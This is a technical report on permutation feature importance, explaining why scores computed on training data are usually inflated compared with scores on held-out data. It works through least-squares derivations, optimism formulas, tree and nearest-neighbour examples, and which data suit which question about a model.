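# Permutation importance on training data and on held-out data

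## What permutation importance measures, and why error on training data is too low

Permutation importance measures how much a fitted prediction model relies on one of its inputs. Statisticians call these inputs predictors, and machine-learning texts call them features. An analyst measures the model's error on a table of rows with recorded outcomes, shuffles the values in one column so that they no longer belong to their rows, and measures the error again. If the error rises a lot, the model was relying on that column, and if it doesn't change, the model was making little or no use of it.

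The analyst can shuffle either the rows used to fit the model or rows held out from fitting. The results can differ a good deal, especially for predictors unrelated to the outcome, because a model's error is usually lower on its training rows than on new ones.

### The algorithm

*Permutation feature importance*, in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, describes the procedure for any fitted model and any table of data. In terms of error, the steps are as follows.

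1. Fit the model, and do not refit it at any later step.
2. Compute the model's average loss on the intact rows. Loss is a number for how wrong one prediction is, such as the squared gap between prediction and outcome. This average is the baseline error.
3. Shuffle one column, leaving the outcomes and all the other columns in place.
4. Compute the same model's average loss on the altered rows. This is the permuted error.
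5. Subtract the baseline error from the permuted error. Repeat the shuffle several times, average the results, restore the column and move on to the next predictor.

Shuffling a column has an advantage over deleting it or filling it with zeros because the model still receives a full set of inputs and the column keeps the same values. Shuffling changes only which row each value belongs to.

Suppose a model predicts a courier's delivery time as two minutes per kilometre plus one minute per floor. The table lists six deliveries, and its right-hand columns repeat the calculation after one random shuffle of the distances.

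| Delivery | Distance (km) | Floors | Actual minutes | Predicted | Squared error | Shuffled distance | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 81 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
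| Average | | | | | 2 | | | 26 |

The baseline error is 2 and the permuted error is 26, so the permutation importance of distance is 24. Most of the increase comes from delivery 2, a short trip that received the longest distance in the table. Delivery 4 received a distance close to its own, and its error did not change. The calculation would be the same whether or not the model was trained on these six deliveries, so you can't tell from the result whether it was.

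Some authors divide the error after the shuffle by the baseline error instead of subtracting. Here the ratio is 26/2 = 13, so the error is thirteen times as large after the shuffle. For one model on one set of rows, both forms put the predictors in the same order, because the baseline is the same for all of them. The difference has the units of the loss, so its size depends on which loss the analyst picked. In scikit-learn's worked example on diabetes data, the same shuffles of body mass index lower a linear model's R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for) by 0.176 and raise its mean squared error by about 873. The ratio has no units, but it is undefined when the baseline error is zero, and a flexible enough model can reach zero error on its training rows.

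### From random forests to any model

Leo Breiman introduced the procedure in *Random Forests* (2001) to help interpret random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the rows. He shuffled each variable in the out-of-bag rows, which a given tree had not been trained on, and reported the percentage rise in the misclassification rate. In one example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. Breiman then reran the forest with that vote as its only input and got a test error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

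Breiman shuffled the inputs to each tree, but Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs to the whole model, so their method works with any prediction function. Their definition uses two rows drawn independently from the population. One row's value of the predictor is replaced with the other's, and the model's expected loss on the altered row is called the "switched" error. They divide this by the ordinary expected loss and call the ratio model reliance. A value of 1 means that scrambling the predictor doesn't change the expected loss, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Values below 1 can occur, for instance when a model's predictions increase with a predictor but the true relation is negative, so that scrambling reduces the loss. They note that the difference could be used instead of the ratio, and that many of their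 results would be similar.

Breiman used a single random shuffle to estimate the switched error from a finite table. Fisher and colleagues instead use every possible pairing of one row's predictor value with another row's remaining data. The courier table has 30 such pairings, with an average squared error of 23.6, which gives an importance of 21.6. The single shuffle that gave 24 was slightly high. Averaging over all 720 possible shuffles gives a permuted error of only 20, because a random shuffle leaves, on average, one row with its own value, and that row's error does not change. Fisher and colleagues exclude these self-pairings to keep the estimate unbiased. The correction is noticeable with six rows but would be negligible with six thousand. In practice most people average a handful of shuffles. The default in scikit-learn is five, according to Debian's copy of the source file *_permutation_importance.py*,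 which also allows either the training data or a hold-out set as input.

The same 30 pairings give the number of floors an importance of about 4.1, so this model relies roughly five times as much on distance as on the number of floors.

### The value to aim at

Any score from a fitted model mixes up how useful the predictor is with how well the model happened to learn to use it. scikit-learn carries a warning on this point: a feature of low importance for a bad model could be very important for a good one. To separate the two, statisticians define a target with no fitted model in it. Take the true conditional mean of the outcome, meaning the average outcome among all cases that share the same predictor values. No other function predicts better under squared error. The importance that this function would have on unlimited data is the population importance of a predictor. Gregorutti, Michel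 and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, write it as

$$I(X_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X_{(j)}))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big],$$

where $f$ is the true conditional mean and $X_{(j)}$ is the set of predictors with the $j$th one replaced by an independent draw from its own distribution.

For an additive model, in which the conditional mean is a sum of separate contributions $f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + \dots$, they prove that the population importance of a predictor is twice the variance of its contribution, $2\,\mathrm{Var}[f_j(X_j)]$. The noise in the outcome adds the same amount to the error before and after the shuffle, so it cancels. The contributions of the other predictors also cancel, because the shuffle doesn't change them. This leaves the average squared difference between the contribution of the real value and that of a random replacement.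 These are two independent draws from the same distribution, so their mean squared difference is twice its variance.

If the contribution is linear, $\beta X_j$, the importance is $2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, which reduces to $2\beta^2$ for a standardised predictor (one rescaled to variance 1). A coefficient of 0.5 then gives an importance of 0.5, and doubling the coefficient quadruples the importance. A null predictor, one with no relation to the outcome, has a coefficient of zero and so a population importance of zero. The formula is easiest to interpret when the predictors are independent, although the proof does not require independence.

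Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2023), in *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and it's Estimator*, define the same quantity and check it by simulation. One of their predictors has variance 1 and a coefficient of −2, so its population importance should be 2 × 4 = 8, and they get 8.00 from 100,000 simulated rows. They then fitted XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and scored it on held-out rows. The average score for this predictor was 58% too low at a training size of 50 and within 1% of the population value at 5,000. Shuffling a column adds little error when the model has learned little, so a held-out score can also miss the population value, though the error on training rows has a different source.

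### Why a model looks better on its own training rows

Analysts commonly split their data into up to three parts. They fit the model on the training set. They keep the validation set out of the fitting and use it to examine the fitted model, for example by computing importance scores. They use the test set only at the end, to measure the error of the finished model. Many people also use the validation set for tuning, which means choosing settings such as the depth of a tree, and the finished model then depends partly on the validation rows.

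The split matters because outcomes contain noise as well as pattern. Fitting pulls the predictions towards the outcomes in the training rows, including their noise. A model overfits when it follows the noise so closely that its predictions on new rows get worse. But even a model with no excess flexibility follows the noise a little, so its training error is a little too low.

Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, traced the problem to using the same data to fit the model and to check it. He called the resulting shortfall in the error rate optimism. In his opening example, a two-parameter model predicts from distance whether a professional football player's 100 field-goal attempts succeeded. It got 31 wrong, and Efron estimated that this error rate of 0.310 was too low by only 0.012. When he fitted the same kind of model to 20 of the kicks picked at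 random, it got 8 wrong, and the estimated shortfall was 0.066. In a simulation with 20 rows, one useful predictor and one null predictor, the error rate on the training rows averaged 0.254, while the true rate was 0.342.

For squared error there is an exact formula for the expected optimism, which Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, state as

$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat{y}_i),$$

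with $n$ the number of training rows, $y_i$ the outcome in row $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction for that row. The covariance refers to an imaginary repetition. Keep the predictor values fixed, draw the noise in the outcomes again, refit, and do this many times over. If the prediction for row $i$ tends to go up whenever the outcome in row $i$ happens to come out high, the covariance is positive. It measures how far each outcome drags its own prediction along with it.

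The formula follows from expanding the squared error. On a training row, the expected squared error is the average of $y_i^2 - 2y_i\hat{y}_i + \hat{y}_i^2$. If we replace $y_i$ with a new outcome drawn at the same predictor values but not used to fit the model, the first and last terms keep the same average. The middle term's average changes because the training outcome covaries with the prediction and the new outcome doesn't. The expected error on the new outcome therefore exceeds the expected training error by twice the covariance between $y_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$. Averaging over the rows gives the formula.

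If a model is fixed before anyone sees the outcomes, its covariance and optimism are both zero, and its error on these rows is an unbiased estimate of its error on fresh outcomes. A model that reproduces every training outcome exactly has a covariance equal to the noise variance $\sigma^2$ in every row, so its optimism is $2\sigma^2$. Its training error is zero, but its error on fresh outcomes includes both the new noise and the old noise that it fitted.

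Ordinary least-squares regression lies in between. With $p$ coefficients, its optimism is exactly $2\sigma^2 p/n$. For a linear model of the correct form with 10 coefficients, fitted to 100 rows with a noise variance of 1, the expected training error is 0.9 and the expected error on fresh outcomes is 1.1. With 50 coefficients, they are 0.5 and 1.5, so the training error is a third of the error it is meant to estimate.

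All of that assumes new outcomes at the old predictor values, and real new rows bring new predictor values too. Rosset and Tibshirani show that for least squares this never makes the expected error smaller. When the predictors follow a normal distribution and the true relation is linear, the optimism becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}\left(2 + \frac{p+1}{n-p-1}\right).$$

With 10 coefficients and 100 rows, the expected gap between training error and error on new rows is 0.21 if the new rows have new predictor values and 0.20 if they keep the old ones, a small difference. With 50 coefficients and the same 100 rows, the gaps are 1.52 and 1.00, and the expected error at new predictor values is about 2.0, four times the training error. However, Rosset and Tibshirani also find that very heavily regularised ridge regression (least squares with a strong penalty on large coefficients) can do better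 at new predictor values than at the old ones.

The count $p$ in these formulas includes useless columns. Adding one null predictor to a correct least-squares model lowers the expected training error by $\sigma^2/n$ and raises the expected error on fresh outcomes by the same amount. Permutation importance on training rows uses the training error as its baseline, and shuffling the null column removes the fit to noise that the column had added.

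## Why the training score is inflated, and when it is too low

The training score is the error after permuting a feature minus the baseline error. Both errors are too low because the model was fitted to the same outcomes used to compute them. The baseline error is usually too low by more, so the score is too large.

### The gap between the two scores

Take one fitted model and one predictor. Write $B$ for the baseline error and $P$ for the permuted error, with a subscript for the rows that supplied them. The training score is $P_{\text{train}} - B_{\text{train}}$ and the held-out score is $P_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{new}}$. Subtracting and reordering gives

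$$\text{training score} - \text{held-out score} = (B_{\text{new}} - B_{\text{train}}) - (P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{train}}).$$

The bracket with the $B$s is the model's ordinary optimism, and the bracket with the $P$s is its optimism on shuffled rows. The training score therefore exceeds the held-out score by the first minus the second. This holds for any model and any loss, because the equation only rearranges four numbers.

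Predictions on shuffled training rows can still be optimistic, because a shuffle changes only one column. Each row keeps its values in all the others, so its prediction can still lean towards the outcome that the row had in training.

Suppose the outcome of row 12 came out 3 units too high by chance, and fitting pulled the model's prediction for that row up by 1 unit. If the prediction would otherwise have been right apart from the chance error, the row's squared error is 4 instead of 9. Shuffling a null column moves row 12 to a different spot among the predictor values, where its outcome pulled the prediction up by only 0.4. The squared error rises to 6.76, although the column has nothing to do with the outcome. The shuffle has removed part of the model's fit to the noise in row 12, and the resulting increase in error is included in the column's training importance.

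For squared error, the covariance formula for optimism turns this into an exact statement. The algebra behind the formula never uses the fact that $\hat{y}_i$ is a prediction at the row's own predictor values. It works just as well for $\hat{y}_i^{\pi}$, the prediction for row $i$ after the shuffle, provided that the shuffle ignores the outcomes. If the new rows have new outcomes but the old predictor values, the expected gap between the scores is

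$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}\big(y_i,\ \hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_i^{\pi}\big).$$

The training score is inflated by twice the average amount, across rows, by which each outcome's influence on its own prediction falls when the column is shuffled.

On held-out rows, a null predictor that is also unrelated to the other predictors has an expected score of zero, even if the model is badly overfitted. Replacing its value in a held-out row with a random one from the same distribution gives a row that is exactly as likely as the original, with the same outcome, so the model has the same expected error on both. This argument fails on training rows because the model was fitted to their particular combinations of values and outcomes, not to the shuffled ones.

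A simulation with XGBoost, the boosted-tree method, agrees with this. In *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025) generated outcomes from nine useful predictors and added 45 null ones. They trained on 50 to 50,000 rows and scored the predictors on held-out rows. When all the predictors were independent, the score of a null predictor stayed close to zero at every training size, even the small sizes at which the model predicted poorly. They also split the expected held-out score into the population importance and several error terms. In the independent case, the terms for the model's bias and variance nearly cancel between intact and shuffled rows. The remaining term is a product containing the change in the true conditional mean when the predictor's value changes, and that change is zero for a null predictor.

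### Least squares, worked through

For least-squares regression, the size of the inflation can be written as a formula. The derivation here is original to this report, except for the steps credited to a source. It assumes a linear model of the correct form, with an intercept and $p$ independent standard normal predictors. Predictor $j$ has true coefficient $\beta_j$ and estimated coefficient $\hat\beta_j$.

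Let $r$ be the model's residual on some row, meaning the outcome minus the prediction. Replacing the row's value $x$ by a shuffled value $x'$ adds $d = \hat\beta_j(x - x')$ to the residual. The squared error changes by

$$(r + d)^2 - r^2 = d^2 + 2rd.$$

The $d^2$ term averages $2\hat\beta_j^2$ on any set of rows, because two independent draws from a distribution with variance 1 have a mean squared difference of 2. So the training and held-out scores differ only in the $2rd$ term.

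On the training rows, that term averages zero. Least squares chooses its coefficients so that the residuals are uncorrelated with every column in the model, and over all possible shuffles they are uncorrelated with the shuffled column too. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the proof. Their version adds up the rows instead of averaging them, and the result is $2\hat\beta_j^2$ times the column's sum of squares around its mean. It doesn't need the predictors to be independent. Dividing by the number of rows, for a column of variance 1, leaves

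$$\text{training score} = 2\hat\beta_j^2.$$

This can never be negative. It is zero only if the estimated coefficient is exactly zero, which doesn't happen with noisy continuous data.

On held-out rows, the residual still contains some of the predictor, because the estimated coefficient is a little off. The leftover part is $(\beta_j - \hat\beta_j)x$. It makes the $2rd$ term average $2\hat\beta_j(\beta_j - \hat\beta_j)$, and adding $2\hat\beta_j^2$ gives

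$$\text{expected held-out score} = 2\hat\beta_j\beta_j.$$

For a null predictor $\beta_j = 0$, so the expected held-out score is exactly zero whatever the estimate. A spurious coefficient on a useless column makes the model's predictions worse, but shuffling that column in the held-out data doesn't change the expected error.

Four possible fits show how the formulas behave.

| True coefficient | Estimated coefficient | Training score | Expected held-out score | Population importance |
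|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.50 |

In the third fit the training score is lower than the held-out score, as happens whenever the estimate falls between zero and the true value. So for a useful predictor the training score is too high on average, but it can be too low in a single fit. For a null predictor it is too high in every fit. In the last row the estimate has the wrong sign, so shuffling the column improves the predictions on held-out rows. The held-out score is therefore negative, which is correct for that model, but the training score is small and positive.

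The expected held-out score is an average over an unlimited supply of new rows. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) gives the score of a null predictor in a linear model on a finite test set. It is twice the estimated coefficient times an average over the test rows. Each row contributes the difference between the predictor's real and shuffled values, multiplied by the sum of the noise and the error in the rest of the model. With independent predictors, this average shrinks towards zero in proportion to one over the square root of the number of test rows, so on a small test set the score of a null predictor scatters on both sides of zero. The paper also shows that one part of the average doesn't shrink if the null predictor is correlated with the others.

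### The size of the inflation

The training score exceeds the held-out score by $2\hat\beta_j(\hat\beta_j - \beta_j)$. Over many refits this averages twice the variance of the estimated coefficient, since least squares is right on average. Rosset and Tibshirani use the standard result for that variance with normal predictors, which is $\sigma^2/(n-p-1)$ for a model without an intercept. Estimating an intercept uses up one more row, so

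$$\text{average inflation} \approx \frac{2\sigma^2}{n - p - 2}.$$

The exact figure is smaller by a factor of $(n-3)/n$, because the variance of a column in a finite sample is not exactly 1.

The inflation given by the formula depends on the noise variance, the number of rows and the number of predictors, but not on a predictor's true coefficient. On average, a strong predictor and a null one therefore get the same amount added to their scores. This hardly matters for the strong predictor, but it is the null predictor's entire score. The inflation shrinks quickly with more data. With 10 predictors and a noise variance of 1, it is 0.023 at 100 rows and 0.0002 at 10,000.

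When $p$ is small, most of the inflation can be explained by counting degrees of freedom. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) reviews the classical definition, which is the sum of the covariances between outcomes and predictions divided by the noise variance. For least squares, this equals the number of fitted coefficients, here $p+1$ with the intercept. Applying the same definition to the shuffled predictions and averaging over all shuffles gives exactly $p$, so shuffling one column removes one degree of freedom. Since optimism at the old predictor values is $2\sigma^2/n$ per degree of freedom, the inflation at those values is exactly $2\sigma^2/n$, even if the predictors are correlated.

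The rest of the inflation appears because real held-out rows have new predictor values. Columns that are independent in the population still correlate a little by chance in a sample, and because of those correlations, errors in the estimated coefficients partly offset one another. They no longer do so on new rows, where the chance correlations are different. With 100 rows and a noise variance of 1, the new predictor values raise the inflation from 0.020 to 0.023 when there are 10 predictors, and from 0.020 to 0.25 when there are 90.

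### A simulation that used both kinds of rows

In their earlier paper, Khan and colleagues compared the two scores directly. They generated 100 rows at a time from

$$Y = X_1 + 2X_1^2 + 2X_2 + \text{noise},$$

with independent standard normal predictors and a noise variance of 25, which is nearly twice the variance of the signal. To this they added between 1 and 40 null predictors. They generated 500 data sets for each number of null predictors and computed the importances in two ways. One was to fit the model to all 100 rows and score it on the same rows. The other was to fit it to two thirds of the rows and score it on the remaining third.

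A predictor's true (population) importance is twice the variance of its contribution. The contribution of $X_2$ has variance 4, so its importance is 8. The contribution of $X_1$ has variance 1 from the linear part and 8 from the squared part, so its importance is 18.

They fitted two models, one with the correct form, which includes a squared term for $X_1$, and one that was linear in every predictor. The inflation formula gives a prediction for each. In the linear model, the missing squared term acts as extra noise for the null predictors and raises the noise variance from 25 to 33.

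| Null predictors | Predicted training score of each, correct model | Predicted training score of each, linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 1.18 |

Khan and colleagues found the same pattern. With the full data, the average score of the null predictors was above zero for both models and rose as they added more null predictors. With the split, it stayed very close to zero throughout. The full-data score for $X_2$ overstated its importance under both models, and the error grew with the number of null predictors. The score from the split was closer to the true value of 8. For $X_1$, the full-data score was also too high under the correct model.

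The score of 0.9 for a null predictor is an average, and it is small next to the true importances of 8 and 18 for the two real predictors. The scores of the 40 null predictors should vary around that average as squares of normally distributed coefficients do, and the largest would typically be about 5. An analyst who scores the model on its training rows would then see a useless column with more than half the true importance of $X_2$. The 40 null scores add up to about 36, which is more than the real predictors' combined true importance of 26.

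The linear model's low score for $X_1$ is a different kind of failure. Because $X_1$ and its square are uncorrelated, the best straight line has a slope of 1 in $X_1$, and the importance of $X_1$ to that line is 2 instead of 18. Khan and colleagues report that the linear model could not identify the importance of $X_1$, and they attribute this to its wrong form. More data or splitting the data wouldn't help, because the score accurately describes a model that ignores most of the effect of $X_1$.

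With 40 null predictors, training on only two thirds of the rows raises the variance of each coefficient in the correct model from about 0.45 to about 1.2. The expected held-out score of $X_2$ is still 8, because under least squares $2\hat\beta_j\beta_j$ averages $2\beta_j^2$ however noisy the estimate is. Methods that shrink weak effects, such as XGBoost, don't have this property, so a smaller training set can lower their held-out scores.

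### Uneven inflation in trees

Least squares fits one coefficient per column, so the inflation is the same on average for each standardised column. A decision tree can split on one column once and on another fifty times, which gives it far more chances to fit noise using the second column.

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, worked out this unevenness for impurity importance, which is scikit-learn's default score for random forests. It involves no shuffling. It adds up, over every split on a predictor, how much the split reduced the variance of the outcomes among the training rows that reached it, with more weight for splits that more rows reached. They use the fact that a tree's predictions are identical to those of a least-squares regression with one specially built column per split,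 so the number of splits plays the part of the number of coefficients. For a tree with its splits fixed in advance, the expected importance of a predictor is its value on noise-free outcomes plus

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \times \text{number of splits on the predictor}}{n}.$$

They call the effect "differential optimism bias". It is the same idea as the inflation of the training score, but with the optimism divided among the predictors. With 100 rows and a noise variance of 1, a null predictor with 20 splits gains 0.20 in impurity importance from noise alone, while a yes/no predictor with a single split gains 0.01. Even if the yes/no predictor truly accounts for 0.1 of the outcome's variance, it ranks below the null one. The gain per split from noise is half the $2\sigma^2/n$ per coefficient found above, because permutation importance includes the variance of a contribution twice and impurity importance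 includes it once.

Trees normally choose their splits using the same outcomes, so the splits follow the noise. Agarwal and colleagues therefore expect more overfitting than their formula gives. The standard tree-growing algorithm also makes fewer splits on columns that have few distinct values or are highly correlated with others. A useful predictor of either kind can therefore score lower than a null predictor with many distinct values.

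Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that impurity importance equals the covariance, across a tree's training rows, between the outcome and the predictor's contribution to the tree's predictions. That contribution was computed from the same outcomes, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. If every predictor is null and the tree grows until each leaf holds a single row, the importances add up to the entire variance of the outcomes. Li, Wang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the total importance of null predictors, and this limit rises with tree depth and falls as the minimum leaf size increases.

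The training score of a tree model should be inflated unevenly across columns for the same reason. Shuffling a column with many splits sends more rows to leaves fitted to other rows' outcomes, so more of the memorised noise is lost. The exact formula for impurity importance does not apply to the training score, though.

### A model that memorises everything

In all the examples so far, shuffling a column reduces the optimism of the intact predictions. How much it does so depends on the model, and one-nearest-neighbour prediction shows both extremes. This model copies the outcome of the training row closest to the one it is predicting. Each training row is closest to itself, so the baseline error on the training data is zero. The numbers below are again new calculations, for 1,000 training rows with independent standard normal predictors and a noise variance $\sigma^2$ of 1. The true outcome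 depends on only one predictor, with a slope of 1, so that predictor has a population importance of 2.

With one useful predictor and one null predictor, the data are a thousand points in a plane. The points are close together, so shuffling a row's null value nearly always moves the row next to some other row, and the model then predicts that other row's outcome. The two rows have almost the same value of the useful predictor and therefore almost the same true average, but their noise is independent. The expected squared difference between their outcomes is about $2\sigma^2$, so the null predictor gets a training score of about 2. The useful predictor gets about 4, half of which is real.

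On held-out rows the model's baseline error is already about $2\sigma^2$, because a new row's noise and its neighbour's noise are independent. Shuffling the null column doesn't change that error, so the held-out score is zero. On training rows, the intact predictions reproduce their outcomes exactly and have the maximum optimism of $2\sigma^2$. The permuted predictions have almost none, so the training score is inflated by about $2\sigma^2$. If the model averages the five nearest rows, including the row itself, each outcome has a fifth of the pull on its own prediction and the inflation is a fifth as large.

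Adding 98 more null predictors brings the total to 100. Shuffling one column moves a row by a squared distance of 2 on average, and by about 20 in the most extreme of the 1,000 rows. The squared distance from a row to another row averages 200, and even to the nearest one it is usually more than 100. So after the shuffle, every row is still closest to its own original. The model copies the same outcome as before, so the permuted error and the training score are zero for all 100 predictors, including the one that determines the outcome.

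Here the training score is too low. The same model does use the useful predictor a little on held-out rows, since the nearest of 1,000 rows tends to have a somewhat similar value of it. A rough calculation puts the predictor's held-out score at 0.5. That is a quarter of the population importance, because the model learned poorly, but it is clearly above the training score of zero. The identity still holds. Both training errors are zero, so each optimism equals the corresponding error on new rows, and the permuted error on new rows is the larger of the two.

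Both cases have a baseline error of zero and the same optimism at the old predictor values, like any model that reproduces its training outcomes. Patil and colleagues point out that all such models have exactly $n$ degrees of freedom, even though some predict new rows well and others very badly. So you can't tell from the training error whether the training score will be too high or too low. That depends on how far a row can move before the model stops returning the outcome it memorised for that row.

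With few predictors, a high training score for a column in this model may reflect memorised noise. With many predictors, every column can score zero even though the predictions depend entirely on the inputs, because each column is too small a part of the distance to matter by itself.

### Why the ratio explodes

The inflation is worse when analysts divide the permuted error by the baseline error. On training rows, overfitting raises the permuted error relative to the baseline and also lowers the baseline itself, which is the denominator, so the ratio grows even more.

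Least squares again gives the numbers. For a null predictor, the average permuted error divided by the average baseline error on the training rows is about

$$1 + \frac{2n}{(n-p-1)(n-p-2)}.$$

The noise variance cancels, leaving only the number of rows and how close the number of predictors comes to it. The averages below are for 100 rows and a noise variance of 1.

| Predictors | Baseline error, training rows | Null predictor's training score | Ratio on training rows | Baseline error, held-out rows | Ratio on held-out rows |
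|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 1.09 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 12.4 | 1 |
| 95 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 18 | 33.0 | 1 |

With 95 predictors, shuffling a useless column multiplies the model's error on the training rows by 18. On new rows the model's error is 33, and the shuffle doesn't change it on average. The difference form is also inflated, at 0.67, but it grows more slowly than the ratio as the number of predictors nears the number of rows. Between the last two lines of the table, the difference rises less than threefold, while the ratio rises from 3.8 to 18.

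One-nearest-neighbour prediction is the extreme case. With two predictors, the training-row ratios for the useful column and the null column are both a positive number divided by zero, so we can't use them to tell the columns apart. With 100 predictors, both ratios are zero divided by zero.

This isn't a reason to avoid ratios on held-out rows, where memorisation can't bring the baseline error of a noisy outcome close to zero. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026), a meta-regression of how accurately models perform, uses held-out ratios. It splits the data into five folds, trains on four and shuffles the feature only in the fifth, then defines importance as the permuted root mean squared error divided by the original one. Taking the root also makes large ratios smaller, so a ratio of 18 in squared error becomes about 4.2. It doesn't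 fix the problem on training rows, because the root of a number near zero is still near zero.

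## Deciding which data answer the question being asked

People compute permutation importance to learn which features a fitted model relies on, which help that model predict new cases, or which matter in the population regardless of the model used.

One least-squares fit can give a different answer to each question. In the earlier example, the true coefficient is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.6. Shuffling the column changes the predictions by an average squared distance of 0.72 but raises the expected error on new rows by only 0.60, and the population importance is 0.50. All three numbers are correct, so the analyst has to choose the question before choosing the rows.

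| Question | Score that suits it | Rows it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What does this model rely on? | How far its predictions move when the predictor changes | Rows like those the model will be used on, with or without outcomes |
| What helps this model predict new cases? | Held-out score | Held-out rows with outcomes |
| What matters in the population? | Held-out score of a model close to the true conditional mean | Held-out rows with outcomes, and enough training rows to get close |

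The LMU Munich lecture slides *Introduction to loss-based feature importance* use models of COVID risk to show the difference between a feature that affects a model's predictions and one that contains information about the outcome. An overfitted model's predictions can depend on a column of pure noise, which contains no information about the risk. An underfitted model can ignore a person's number of contacts, even though that number does contain information about the risk.

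### The case for each kind of row

Christoph Molnar has changed his advice on whether to use training or held-out data in his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. In an older version of the chapter, *Feature Importance*, he made a case for each and said he would "let you decide for yourself". His argument for held-out data was that error estimates from training data are "garbage", so importance scores based on them are garbage too. In the third edition's chapter, *Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar (2025) tells readers to use unseen data, because training data can make irrelevant features look important.

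Dankers, in *PFI*, a chapter of a seminar book from LMU Munich, recommends training data for measuring how much the model relies on a variable, and test data for measuring how much the variable contributes to performance on unseen data. On this view, a null predictor's high importance on training data is not a mistake, because the model did learn to use it.

There is also a practical argument for using the training data. Most people want to fit their final model to every row they have, which leaves none to hold out for scoring. They could hold some rows out and score a model fitted to the rest, but that is not the model they will use.

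Dankers also compared importance on training and test data for a boosted-tree model with four independent predictors, all of which affected a yes/no outcome. With a well-tuned model, the importance ratios ran from 1 to 2.4 on test data and from 1.1 to 4 on training data. When Dankers deliberately overfitted the model, the test ratios hardly changed, but the training ratios spread much further apart. The predictors kept the same order throughout, but the data had no null predictor that could have overtaken a useful one. The larger training ratios do not show that the overfitted model relied more on its inputs, because overfitting also shrinks the baseline error in the denominator.

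### Does the training score measure reliance?

For squared error, we can check with the split from the least-squares derivation, which holds for any model. Shuffling changes a row's error by $d^2 + 2rd$, where $r$ is the residual and $d$ is the amount the shuffle adds to it. The prediction shift, $d^2$, depends only on how far the prediction moved, while the residual term, $2rd$, also depends on the outcome.

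Under least squares, the residual term averages zero on the training rows, so the training score equals the average prediction shift and the argument for using training rows holds exactly. The argument also holds for a model that reproduces every training outcome, because all its residuals are zero.

Training scores overstate reliance for models that shrink their predictions. Suppose the columns are uncorrelated and least squares would give a predictor a coefficient of 0.6, but a ridge penalty halves it to 0.3. A least-squares model fitted to other data also has a coefficient of 0.3. Both models use the predictor in the same way, and both have a prediction shift of 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. The least-squares model has a training score of 0.18, but the ridge model has a training score of 0.36, because its residuals still contain the part of the coefficient that the penalty removed. If the predictor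 is null, the 0.6 was noise in the training outcomes, and the extra 0.18 comes from the model's agreement with that noise. Boosted trees that stop early also shrink their predictions, so their training scores should overstate reliance too.

The held-out score doesn't measure reliance either. Its expected value is zero for a null predictor, even though shuffling the column changes the predictions by 0.18.

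The prediction shift can also mislead if you compute it on the training rows. In the nearest-neighbour example with 100 predictors, shuffling any one column leaves every training prediction unchanged, so the shift is zero for every predictor, even though predictions on new rows do change. It is therefore safer to compute the shift on rows that the model was not fitted to. Those rows need no recorded outcomes, so an analyst with some unlabelled cases can measure reliance without giving up any training data, which weakens the practical argument for using training rows.

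### Measures that don't use the error

Several existing methods measure how much a model's predictions change. Fisher and colleagues cite one by Datta and colleagues (2016), which permutes a set of variables and measures the change in predictions regardless of the effect on the loss. Molnar now recommends SHAP importance or partial dependence importance to readers who want to know which features the model used.

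SHAP starts from a single prediction. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) describes it as giving each feature its average marginal contribution across all possible subsets of the features. The usual importance score is the mean absolute SHAP value over many rows. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes as one feature varies, and its importance score measures how much that curve varies. Both methods treat the two models with a coefficient of 0.3 alike. If the predictors are independent, each model has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.24 and a partial dependence line with a slope of 0.3.

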